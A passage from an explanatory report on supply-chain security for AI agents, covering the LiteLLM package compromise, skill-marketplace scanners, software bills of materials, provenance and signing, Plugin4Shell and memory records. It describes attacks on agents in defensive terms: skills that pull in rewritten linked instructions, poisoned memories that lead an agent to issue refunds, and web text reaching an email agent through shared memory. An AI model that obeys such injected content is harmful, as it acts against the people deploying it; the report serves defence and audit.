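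The sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says it was about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. According to Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, after that 40-minute window would have ended, and PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, almost three hours after the first release. LiteLLM's advice to customers covers any installation between 10:39 and 16:00, and an investigator should use that wider window.

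Pinning dependencies to fixed versions worked in this case. LiteLLM reports that users were safe if they ran its official Docker image, which bundles fixed versions of its dependencies, or stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier. Users were at risk if their systems fetched the newest version automatically, including through another package that depended on LiteLLM.

#### Who was hurt and who has answered for it

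The best-documented victim is Mercor, a start-up that hires specialists to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to those specialists on 25 June, confirms that the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded personal data. The access lasted days longer than the malicious package did, probably because stolen passwords keep working until someone replaces them. The notice also misdescribes LiteLLM, the component that let the intruder in, as a "code scanning tool", perhaps because the writer confused it with Trivy.

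LiteLLM has explained the failure and corrected much of what caused it. It withdrew the packages, replaced its passwords and rebuilt its release system with separate environments. Mercor is offering the affected people two years of credit monitoring. The courts will have to decide who pays for the rest. Bindley (2026), in *USA*, reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that workers had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor by late April.

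According to ComplianceHub, one of these lawsuits, filed in Texas, also names two companies further up the supply chain: LiteLLM's maker and Delve, through which LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated compliance reports. ComplianceHub stresses that these allegations are unproven. It is also a minor site and gets the date of the attack wrong. None of these accounts reports a ruling or a settlement.

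Underhill (2026) reports in *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* that police arrested two men on 26 August over alleged roles in TeamPCP, the group that ComplianceHub blames for the LiteLLM attack. The figure of more than 500,000 stolen credentials in that case is a total for the group's supply-chain attacks, not for LiteLLM alone.

### What marketplace scanners find

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) is one large public test of whether a marketplace can catch such parts before anyone installs them. It compared three scanners on 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub, the OpenClaw catalogue, on 31 May 2026. An automated reviewer, in nearly all cases OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had judged each skill from the scanners' results and other information, such as the skill's origin. It rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills)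 malicious.

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Share of the 206 malicious skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 4,434 (6.6%) | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared abilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) | 6.8% |

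At least one scanner flagged more than half of all skills, but 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner. Just 468 skills had flags from all three. VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 3,286 skills. If each had flagged the same number of skills at random, both would still have flagged about 2,545 of the same ones, so their overlap was only slightly greater than chance.

Koc and colleagues interpret this as specialisation. VirusTotal checks files for known malware, while SkillSpector checks for instructions that give an agent too much power or hide what a skill does. That explanation is plausible, but the authors have an interest in it because they work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and for the foundation behind OpenClaw. The overlap counts don't depend on the explanation. The shares of malicious skills are less reliable, because the automated reviewer had the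 scanners' results before it classified each skill, and no human labels were released. About a quarter of the skills it classified as malicious had not been flagged by any scanner.

#### Why there are so many false alarms

Scanners often flag a skill for what it can do, regardless of what its author intends. One ClawHub skill uses the user's existing login to copy meeting notes to the user's computer. It does this openly and the user wants it to, but it needs much the same access as a skill for stealing notes would, and SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100.

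Malicious skills are also rare, so even useful warnings will mostly be about harmless ones. The registry itself judged about one in 35 of the skills VirusTotal flagged to be malicious, and about one in 2,300 of those SkillSpector flagged. SkillSpector's flags are meant to inform users of what they are accepting, and a buyer who treats them as evidence of malice will reject half the catalogue.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found that marketplaces report very different rates of bad skills. ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. Differences between their skills can't explain all of this, because scanners also gave different results on the same skills. Five scanners examined 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

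The university researchers suspected that scanners were rating skills without enough context. For example, a skill that changes cloud servers looks dangerous on its own but normal in a project for managing cloud servers. The researchers took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as high risk, and used a language model to compare each with the project around it. Of 2,887 skill-project combinations, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

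The 0.52% is a share of the skills that two tools had already flagged, not the share of all skills that are dangerous. It shouldn't be compared with ClawHub's 46.8%, both for that reason and because the researchers left out ClawHub, whose skills have no surrounding GitHub project to compare. The figure also doesn't measure how many bad skills the scanners missed. AIR's skill, for example, passed every scanner, so it would not have been in the sample.

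The evidence that the remaining 99.48% are harmless is thin as well. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them benign, but a sample that small is still compatible with about 15% of the flagged projects being malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The Paperclip attacker did this by copying a real project about five weeks after their paper appeared. To limit costs, their method read only the start of a few files in each project, so it could easily have missed a command in a separate setup guide.

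Security companies have published much higher rates of actual malware. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research arm of its competitor Palo Alto Networks. Koc and colleagues mention an audit by Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. These figures come only from companies that sell security products. They could still be roughly right for their time, because ClawHub removes skills it judges malicious and a later snapshot would not include them. Neither these figures nor the 0.3% from May can tell a buyer how likely a skill listed today is to be malicious.

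### Why a check at listing misses later changes

Better scanners would reduce false alarms, but a scan would still cover only the files it checks on the day it runs. The Paperclip skills were clean when skills.sh first listed them, so even a perfect scan on 5 July should have passed them. A new scan after every change could have caught the setup guide on 11 July. It would not have caught AIR's switch, because the page that changed was outside the skill. To guard against such a switch, the marketplace would have to follow links and keep checking them, or refuse skills that take instructions from pages their authors can rewrite.

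A stranger can also take over a skill without its author transferring it. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory list skills stored on GitHub, and their installation tools download them from there. If a project's owner renames their GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put a different project at the old address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 vulnerable listings, which pointed to seven abandoned projects. Half of the skills had 25 downloads or fewer, but one had 2,032. The researchers reserved the account names so that nobody else could take them, and advised the marketplaces to host skills directly, as ClawHub does. Hosting prevents this kind of takeover but does not secure links inside a skill.

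If a developer or marketplace cites a clean scan in its defence after an incident, a judge or insurer should ask when the scan ran, which files it covered and whether it followed the links. They should then ask whether the part that failed had changed since it was scanned, which is impossible to determine without a record of the exact version the agent was running.

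## Listing an agent's parts in a bill of materials

One way to keep that record is a machine-readable bill of materials, usually called a software bill of materials (SBOM) when it covers software.

The lack of such lists slowed the response to Log4Shell, a flaw in the free Java library Log4j that became public in December 2021. Programs use Log4j to write log entries. An attacker who got a vulnerable program to log a specially written line of text could make it download and run the attacker's code. A repaired version was soon available, but many companies did not know which of their systems contained Log4j. It had usually arrived inside another package or a purchased product, so staff had to search servers and write to suppliers. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later reported that one cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. A company with accurate lists could have searched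 them for the library's name. Users of LiteLLM faced the same problem in March 2026 if another package had brought it into their systems.

### The minimum fields

In 2021, the US telecommunications agency NTIA set seven minimum fields for a software bill of materials (SBOM): the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifiers, its dependency relationships, the author of the list, and the time of the last update.

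CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which 17 other agencies co-wrote, replaced that baseline on 29 July 2026. It keeps the seven fields, some under clearer names, and adds ten. Three of the new fields give the component's licence, its hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file) and the method used to compute the hash. The other seven cover the list itself, including the tool that generated it and the author's signature.

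Under the 2021 rules, a software bill of materials (SBOM) only had to list a product's direct dependencies. The new rules also cover the dependencies of those dependencies, where Log4j was often hidden. An author who leaves a field empty should now state whether the information is unknown or withheld. After an incident, a judge can use that statement to tell whether a supplier didn't know what its product contained or chose not to disclose it. The new rules create no legal duty, although EU law separately requires many manufacturers to keep an SBOM.

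### A shop's agent in the standard fields

Suppose the shop's refund agent uses one model, one hosted memory service and two plugins. The order plugin is an npm package that runs on the agent developer's server. The refund plugin is a remote MCP server run by a payment company. With invented names and values, the main component fields might look like this:

| Field | Model | Memory service | Order plugin | Refund plugin |
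|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Model company | Memory company | Independent developer | Payment company |
| Name | Example Model | Example Memory | order-lookup | refund-server |
| Version | Snapshot of 1 September 2026 | Unknown | 1.4.2 | 2.1, according to the payment company |
| Identifier | Model name in the company's interface | Service name in the customer's account | npm package name and version | Name in the MCP registry |
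| Hash | Unknown | Unknown | Fingerprint of the package | Unknown |
| Licence | Commercial terms | Commercial terms | Open source | Commercial terms |
| Dependency | Agent needs it | Agent needs it | Agent needs it | Agent needs it |

The order plugin fits these fields well. If someone finds a flaw in version 1.4.2, the developer can search the list for that version, and an investigator can check a saved copy of the package against the hash. With a list like this, a company could have checked at once whether it was running version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, which copied emails to an outsider.

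A skill fits less well in a bill of materials, because CISA allows authors to leave out files that contain no code, and a skill may consist entirely of written instructions. The malicious setup guide in the cloned Paperclip skills was such a file. A developer who lists skills should therefore include a hash of each skill's entire folder.

For the memory service, the fields that identify exactly what was running are mostly empty. The provider may not publish version numbers, and it can replace the model that extracts memories without telling anyone. The agent developer has no file to hash. Only the provider can list the service's own suppliers, such as a model company and a database company. The refund plugin's version is little more useful, since nobody outside the payment company can check it.

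CISA warns that issuing a new list for every change to hosted software could overwhelm both the provider and the customer, and it suggests that customers could fetch snapshots through an interface instead. It leaves any extra fields for hosted services or AI to future work.

### What the extensions for AI record

*Driving AI Transparency* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) recounts that CISA argued in 2023 that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should include AI models and the data they depend on. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for these lists. They cover the model and its training data in detail, but describe a memory service only indirectly, as a database or an outside interface in the system's data flow. The group considered a field for how much an AI system decides on its own and recognised that this mattered for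 agents, but left it out, partly because countries may handle the question differently.

Most SBOMs use CycloneDX or SPDX, and both formats already cover more than ordinary packages. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7, which covers services and machine learning models. CycloneDX has had entries for services since 2020, so a developer can list a hosted memory service today. SPDX has separate fields for AI models and datasets. In January 2026, SPDX (2026) released a test version of specification 3.1, which adds services. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, explains that lists of packages are insufficient for cloud systems, and lists the security of AI agents as a topic for the next test version.

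CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December. The new version would record what an agent may do, which tools it may call, where a human must approve, and what the agent actually did. It would also name whoever made each claim. If a supplier and an independent auditor disagreed about a plugin, the same document could include both findings.

Researchers have proposed bills of materials specifically for agents. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that these should include an MCP server's tool names and descriptions as well as its installed package, because the names and descriptions influence what the model does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding the agent's standing instructions, its initial memory and the servers it connects to. Its sample entry for a file-handling server lists the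 server's name, version, hash and signature, along with its permissions to read one folder and write to another.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It adds fields for permissions, credentials, memory, human approval and logs, and refers to ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs) for the rest. Developers can include a hash of a confidential prompt instead of its text.

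| List | Models | Data | Tools | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Version, producer, hash, training, licence | Origin, sensitivity and licence of datasets | Software the system depends on | Interfaces the system uses |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Machine learning models | Kinds of data each service handles | Software components | Providers and their links to components |
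| SPDX 3.1, test version | Architecture, training, performance, dependencies | Sources, processing, quality, licences | Software packages | Data location, suppliers, availability, vulnerabilities |
| Dutta and Moharir | Provider, version, hosting | Sources the agent searches, memory, retention | Permissions, side effects, approvals | Endpoints and scope of credentials |

Dutta and Moharir compared their proposed bill of materials with earlier types on 16 capabilities. Theirs covered 14, while an ordinary SBOM covered 1 and two types of AI bill of materials covered 1.5 and 2. Since they chose the capabilities themselves, the scores mainly show that their proposal has fields the others lack, not that those fields prevent failures.

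### The same agent with the fields it needs

For the shop's agent, five more fields would cover most of what the standard list leaves out. The values are again invented.

| Field | Model | Memory service | Order plugin | Refund plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Receives the full prompt; can only request actions | Reads and writes customer memories | Reads orders | Pays refunds; staff approve any above €50 |
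| Endpoint | Model company's European interface | Memory company's European interface | None; runs locally | Payment company's server |
| Data location | Ireland | Germany, with backups in Ireland | Developer's server | Netherlands |
| Last behavioural change | 1 September 2026: new snapshot | 3 November 2026: new extraction model | 14 August 2026: version 1.4.2 | 20 October 2026: new refund rules |
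| Sub-suppliers | Cloud host | Cloud host, extraction-model company, database company | Authors of two npm packages | Cloud host |

Suppose the agent refunds a stranger on 10 November because of a memory record from 1 November. The date of the last behavioural change shows that the old extraction model wrote the record, so an investigator who feeds the original conversation to the service now would be testing the wrong model. The sub-supplier field shows who else to ask, but the investigator must use the list for 1 November because the provider may have changed suppliers when it changed the model. The developer therefore has to keep every dated version of the list.

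Existing formats already cover some of these fields. SPDX's services profile includes data location and the provider's own suppliers. The G7 elements' closest equivalent to a behavioural date is the time of the last update, which is listed for the model and the whole system but not for each outside service. A memory provider would have to report its own changes, because the developer often can't see them.

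The permissions field should come from the agent's actual settings and credentials, not from the plugin author's description. Bhardwaj (2026) points out in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that MCP servers declare the inputs and outputs of their tools but not the access they need. A server that provides file search may also be able to run any command.

### What nobody can list in advance

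Some agents look for plugins while they run, so a list made before launch can't name every plugin they will use. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) proposes software that detects modules loaded during operation and updates the list. Before launch, a developer can also list the marketplaces the agent may use and the most access any plugin may have. The agent's control software should then log each plugin's version or hash when it loads, because otherwise the list only shows what the agent could have used.

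Memory contents are even harder to list. CISA expects a new SBOM with every software release, but memories change between releases. The survey's proposal includes the memory an agent starts with, which may be out of date once the agent has served its first customer. A bill of materials can usefully identify the memory service, its settings and the store that holds the records, but the records need a separate history of where each one came from and what changed it.

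### Dependency graphs and lockfiles

A list of parts doesn't show how one part can affect another. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds an agent dependency graph from an agent's source code. The graph links agents, models, prompts, tools, memory and approval rules, and shows where information and control can pass between them.

In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email after approval. The two agents share a memory. An ordinary list would contain a search tool, an email tool and a memory store. The graph also shows that text from a web page could reach the email agent through the shared memory, and that the email tool requires approval. For someone investigating memory poisoning, these details are more useful than the names of the three parts.

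Wang and colleagues examined 5,399 projects and found 238 (4.4%) in which text from a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. These are only possible routes for an attack, because one can't tell from source code what a model will do. The software supports only five development frameworks and does not cover finished agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, to which users add their own plugins.

Bhardwaj proposes a similar graph for skills and uses it to create a lockfile, a record of the exact versions to install. Ordinary package managers such as npm already use lockfiles. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, works in four steps:

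1. It records which other skills each version needs, which it conflicts with, and what access it requires.
2. It searches for a combination of versions that satisfies all these conditions and stays within the access the user allows. If there is none, it reports which condition caused the problem.
3. It writes the chosen versions, their hashes and the permitted access to a lockfile. It can also produce a bill of materials in CycloneDX format.
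4. At installation, it computes each skill's hash again. A mismatch means that someone has changed the skill or that the lockfile is damaged.

The search takes a median of 27 milliseconds on graphs of 1,000 nodes, which is fast enough for everyday use. If a user had locked the clean Paperclip skills before 11 July, reinstalling them after the attacker added the setup guide would have produced a mismatch. But a lockfile, like any other form of pinning, would not have detected AIR's switch of the linked page. Bhardwaj also describes MCPShield, which keeps hashes of MCP server configurations. For a remote server, an unchanged configuration can show where the agent connects, but not what code runs there.

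### How accurate the lists are

Tools can produce very different lists for the same agent. Wang and colleagues ran their own software and three existing tools on 100 agent projects, and each completed at least 98.

| Tool | All components | Models | Tools, MCP servers and skills | Memory stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's AI BOM | 141 | 90 | 4 | 3 |
| Drako | 971 | 201 | 194 | None |
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 260 | 565 | 37 |
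| Trusera | 3,615 | 236 | None | None |

The totals differ partly because the tools look for different things. Trusera's total is high because it lists many ordinary software packages. But the results also differ for models, which all four tools are designed to detect, and two of the tools reported no memory stores. A buyer who receives a list without a memory service therefore can't assume that the agent has none. Wang and colleagues' own software found the most models, tools and memory stores, but a longer list may also contain more errors.

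Similar disagreements can arise with ordinary software because, as *TAIBOM* (2025) explains, some generators examine finished programs, while others use package metadata or source code. CISA's new fields for the tool and the stage at which it ran should help readers interpret these differences, but they don't show which components are missing (TechInformed, *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*). Neither does a signature, which only confirms who signed the list and that it hasn't changed since. CISA's minimum elements don't include a test for completeness, but CISA suggests using other tools to look for unlisted components.

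Even a complete list can give false reassurance if nobody has reported the flaws in its components. RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026) mentions 360,000 packages with undisclosed vulnerable code in Maven, a catalogue of Java software. Spice Labs sponsored the discussion and its founder took part, so the number needs independent confirmation.

### Whether anyone uses them

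A common objection is that suppliers produce these lists to satisfy customers or regulators, and nobody reads them. Even supporters partly agree. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) describes an interview in which Allan Friedman, who helped establish SBOMs, argues that knowing what software contains is only the beginning. The G7 group likewise states that a list isn't enough by itself and has to feed into tools that check for vulnerabilities. Research that Dutta and Moharir review found that practitioners value SBOMs but struggle with the tools, with trusting the data and with adoption. CISA maintains that organisations with SBOMs respond to new flaws much faster, but gives no figures.

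Software can compare a bill of materials with databases of known flaws so that people don't have to read every list, but this comparison often fails for agents. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing the AI Agent* that many AI components are missing from the databases, and that labels such as "latest" can't be compared with a range of affected versions. The comparison can fail even with ordinary version numbers. Databases disagree about which versions of Mem0 contain CVE-2026-31241, so whether a company gets a warning could depend on which database it uses.

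Software can also compare two versions of a list and stop a release if a plugin has gained new powers. Dutta and Moharir tested this by making 33 changes to their descriptions of 13 agents, such as removing an approval step or switching off logs, and their software detected all 33. This is limited evidence, because they made the changes in the same fields that the software compares. If a remote plugin gains a new power and nobody updates the list, the comparison will miss it.

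Developers can get the most from bills of materials by generating them automatically at each release, checking them against vulnerability databases and blocking releases that add unapproved permissions. They should also store each list with the agent's logs. Even if nobody opened the list before a failure, an investigator can use it to identify the suppliers and versions involved. It may also show that the developer had listed a component known to be vulnerable and did nothing about it.

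## Checking that the part running is the part reviewed

The agent developer's list may show version 1.4.2 of the shop's order plugin while the server runs different code, because someone replaced the file or an update arrived after the review. Developers can guard against this with hashes, signatures, build provenance and pinning.

### What the four checks prove

A hash proves that a file is unchanged since the reviewer read it, provided the server recomputes the hash before running the file. The reviewer should store the original hash away from the download, since an attacker who can replace a package on a website can usually replace a hash posted beside it.

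A signature proves whose key or account was used to release a file. Traditionally, a publisher signs with a private key that must stay secret for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, makes such keys unnecessary. According to Sigstore's *Tooling*, its main parts are Fulcio, which issues a temporary certificate to a person or automated build that has proved its identity, and Rekor, which records the signing in a public log. Publishers can watch the log for releases under their name that they did not make.

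Build provenance is a record showing which source code a package came from and which process produced it. The build platform, which turns source code into a finished package, writes and signs this record. In-toto, an open framework, supplies the usual format, a signed claim about a file identified by its hash. A project can also use in-toto to list the steps every release must go through and who may carry out each one. Customers can then check the signed records against that list.

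Pinning a plugin to one version blocks later versions. If the developer pinned a bad version, the plugin stays on it, and pinning would not have stopped AIR from switching a linked page. A pin is an instruction to the software that installs the plugin, so it works only if that software applies it.

### How hard provenance is to fake

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that grades protection against tampering. SLSA's *Build* levels run from 0, which requires nothing, to 3:

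- **Level 1:** The build platform produces provenance, but anyone can easily forge it. It mainly catches mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong copy of the source code.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build platform signs the provenance, so customers can detect changes made after the build.
- **Level 3:** The platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps.

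Level 3 would not have stopped the LiteLLM attackers from stealing publishing passwords, but it could have made those passwords less useful. The malicious versions bypassed LiteLLM's official build, so they would have lacked its provenance, and customers who required that provenance could have rejected them. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* describes another campaign, across 384 packages, in which attackers typically published with stolen credentials and without provenance. Developers should not install a new version that lacks provenance if the package normally has it.

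According to SLSA, the standard does not cover code quality or producers who deliberately write malicious software. The developer of postmark-mcp could have obtained valid provenance for his malicious line of code, although the provenance would have named his repository, not Postmark's.

### One plugin from download to first run

Suppose the agent developer wants to install the order plugin, an npm package. The procedure below follows SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification and adds precautions for installing and starting the plugin.

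1. Write down what a genuine copy should look like: the version and hash that the reviewer approved, the author's official source repository, and the build platforms the developer trusts. If the author has not named an official source, the developer can record the provenance of the first version and investigate any later difference.
2. Download the package without running it. npm packages can contain scripts that run during installation. npm can turn these off, but GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warns that dependencies fetched directly from Git repositories can run code anyway, and advises blocking them.
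3. Compute the package's hash and compare it with the approved one.
4. Check that a trusted build platform signed the provenance and that the provenance contains the same hash. Without the second comparison, an attacker could attach genuine provenance from another package.
5. Compare the source repository and build settings with the expected ones, and reject settings that the checking software does not recognise. The Janssen Project, which makes open-source identity software, publishes ready-made commands for this in Janssen Project's *slsa verification*. The user supplies the file, its provenance, the expected repository and the expected version.
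6. Repeat the checks for the plugin's dependencies as far as possible. Some will have no provenance.
7. Install the copy that passed, confirm that the installed files match it, and start the plugin with only the permissions it needs.

Software has to do most of this checking. The company Bloom Security estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). The figures come from Bloom's own customers and leave out the packages' dependencies, but even a tenth as many packages would be too many to check by hand.

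### When valid signatures cover hostile code

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the company's build system and inserted hostile code whenever it built Orion. SolarWinds signed the altered program and released it as a normal update. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

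Checking the signatures would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because they were genuine. Reading Orion's official source code would not have helped either, because the attackers changed it only during the build. SLSA's higher levels would have made the attack harder, but even Level 3 depends on the build platform being uncompromised. Building the same source on a second, independent system and comparing the hashes is a stronger check, but it works only if the build produces identical files each time. SolarWinds could have set up this check, but its customers could not, because they did not have the source code.

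In September 2026, an attacker got valid provenance for a hostile version of the MCP server dforge-mcp without breaking into any build platform. The package used npm's trusted publishing, which lets a project's automated build publish releases without a long-lived password. According to the security company CloudSEK, whose findings Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, someone used a maintainer's account to change the source code and the build instructions. GitHub's build system then produced version 0.2.21 with valid provenance, and it was the latest version for just under 36 minutes.

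The attack put developers at risk if they accepted any release with valid provenance, but not if they had pinned an earlier version. If earlier releases came from tagged versions of the source, checking for the expected tag might also have caught the attack, because the attacker set the build to start after any change to the main branch. Blocking installation scripts would not have helped, since the hostile code ran when the server started. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack compromised any organisation.

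Provenance was still useful after the attack because an investigator can use the public log to trace the attacker's exact change to the maintainer's account. PyPI's *Security model* says maintainers should protect such automated builds as they would a password, so a maintainer who left them open would have to explain why. CloudSEK found no exploited flaw in npm or GitHub, but it could not establish how the attacker got in.

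### Plugin4Shell

Pinning failed in four coding agents because they did not verify what they had fetched. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, names Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Even after a marketplace had reviewed a plugin and pinned it to the reviewed version, whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code. The agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. According to AIR, this could happen without any action by the user, and the hostile code would have the same access as the employee running the agent.

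The remedy is to compare the fetched code with the pin and stop if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 21 September, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR benefits from claiming that other marketplaces cannot fully close the gap, because it sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected. But the claim is sound, because the agent does the fetching and only its developer can add the missing comparison. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that OpenAI's change log also supports AIR's account, since it lists a new check on plugin versions.

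A deployer who pinned a reviewed plugin before the fix has a good defence. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation even described pinned Copilot plugins as unaffected by later changes to the repository. Anyone still running an old version of Codex months after the fix has a weaker defence. Claude Code users have a better excuse for updating late, because Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 did not mention the fix.

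### The npm trusted-publishing flaw

To use trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may release a package. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number, but npm checked only the repository's name until the first release from it. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository before then, a stranger could register the old name, as with the abandoned skill listings, and publish new versions of the package.

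Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that the company Bloom found more than 1,500 packages exposed to takeover, with over a million combined downloads a month. Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own package and does not know whether anyone used it against real users. A hijacked release would have carried valid provenance naming the attacker's repository.

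*GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the flaw applied only if the repository had never published the package. No earlier release could therefore have had provenance from that repository. A developer who compared each release with the previous one should have noticed the change, but a new customer would have had nothing to compare.

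Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a change on 2 October. New publishing permissions now expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses them, and the first successful release ties the permission to the repository's permanent number. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say in its statement whether it also did this for permissions already in use. If someone had exploited the flaw that summer, the maintainer would have shared responsibility because they left an old name in the settings. But GitHub would have been more responsible, because it had confirmed the problem on 9 June and could protect every package at once.

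### Substitutes for hosted memory services

Customers of a hosted memory service or a remote plugin have no file to check. They can use five substitutes, but none fully replaces checking the file.

| Substitute | What it establishes | Who vouches for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 audit report | The provider had certain security controls | An accounting firm that the provider pays | Which version runs today |
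| Notice of change | The provider says it changed something on a given date | The provider | Changes it does not announce |
| Public log of versions | The provider released a particular version and cannot quietly rewrite that history | The provider, with a log that outsiders can monitor | Whether the service runs that version |
| Attested hardware | Which software a server started | The chip manufacturer | Whether the software is any good, and what other servers do |
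| Repeated tests | How the service handled chosen examples | The customer | Everything the customer did not test |

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A Type 2 report might show that engineers needed approval to change the extraction model, but it would not show which model wrote a particular record on 1 November. A certificate alone proves little, and LiteLLM had security certifications too, so buyers should check which systems the auditor examined and which exceptions the auditor found.

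Using attested hardware is the closest equivalent to checking a file. The processor computes a hash of the software as it starts, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Before sending a conversation, the customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a published version. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, combines this with a public log of software. Apple's devices send data only to servers whose attested software is listed in the log.

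A memory provider could do the same, but the proof would cover only the attested servers. If the service sends conversations to an outside model for extraction, that model could change without affecting the hash. Someone with physical access to the server may also be able to defeat the protection, so customers still have to trust whoever runs the data centre. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from protected servers with less than $1,000 of equipment.

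Repeated tests can reveal changes that the provider never announced, and they don't require its cooperation. The shop could send the same invented conversations every night from an ordinary-looking account and inspect the resulting records. In one conversation, the customer could ask for a refund only if the replacement can't arrive by Friday. If a later record omits that condition, the shop knows that something has changed.

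A small set of tests will miss rare faults. Suppose a new extraction model corrupts one conversation in 100. A test of 50 similar conversations has about a 60% chance of missing the fault, and the shop would need about 300 for a 95% chance of catching it. Even 300 would probably miss a fault that appears only with a particular phrase, such as one an attacker has chosen.

### Choosing checks by what a part can do

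How much checking a part needs depends on the worst it could do, however reputable its maker. An agent developer can decide as follows:

1. List what the part could do with the credentials it actually holds.
2. Choose checks and limits to match, as in the table below.
3. Wait a few days before accepting new releases. This would have kept out the hostile versions of LiteLLM and dforge-mcp, which were available for a few hours at most, but not the Paperclip skills, which stayed up for three weeks. Urgent security fixes should skip the wait after someone has read the changes.
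4. Make a failed check stop the installation, and record the name of anyone who overrides it.
5. Store the hashes, provenance and test results with the agent's logs, so that an investigator can tell whether the approved part was running.

| What the part may do | Example | Checks | Limits if the checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public information | Weather plugin | Pinned version and hash | No passwords and no access to the user's files |
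| Read customer data | Order plugin | The same, plus provenance from the expected source | Read-only access to orders, and no connections to other servers |
| Supply the agent's memories | Hosted memory service | Type 2 report, notices of change and nightly tests, with attested hardware for health records and similar data | Send it only the text it needs, and never accept a memory as permission |
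| Pay, send messages or run commands | Refund plugin | Every available check, and a person's review of each change if the code is available | Caps on spending, staff approval and a quick way to disconnect it |

The limits must be set in a system that the part cannot change. A mail server that accepts only approved recipients would have blocked postmark-mcp's hidden copies, but a recipient list inside the plugin would not have. Limits also have to cover repeated actions. The shop requires staff approval for refunds above €50, but a hostile plugin could still pay out €9,800 in 200 refunds of €49. With a daily cap of €500 on the payment account, the shop would lose at most €1,500 if it took three days to notice.

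## Recording where memories come from

A memory service can pass all of these checks and still return a false record. A hash of the service's software covers only its code, and the code is working as designed when it stores a stranger's false claim to have bought order 12345. An investigator needs the record's history to find out why the agent acted on that claim.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security in AI-written software, found that current defences typically check memories when they are stored and do not reassess them later. It recommends integrity checks, version history, expiry and rollback, which databases already have. Integrity checks reveal that someone altered a record but not that its content is harmful, so a record that was false when it was stored will pass if nobody has changed it since.

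### What a memory record should carry

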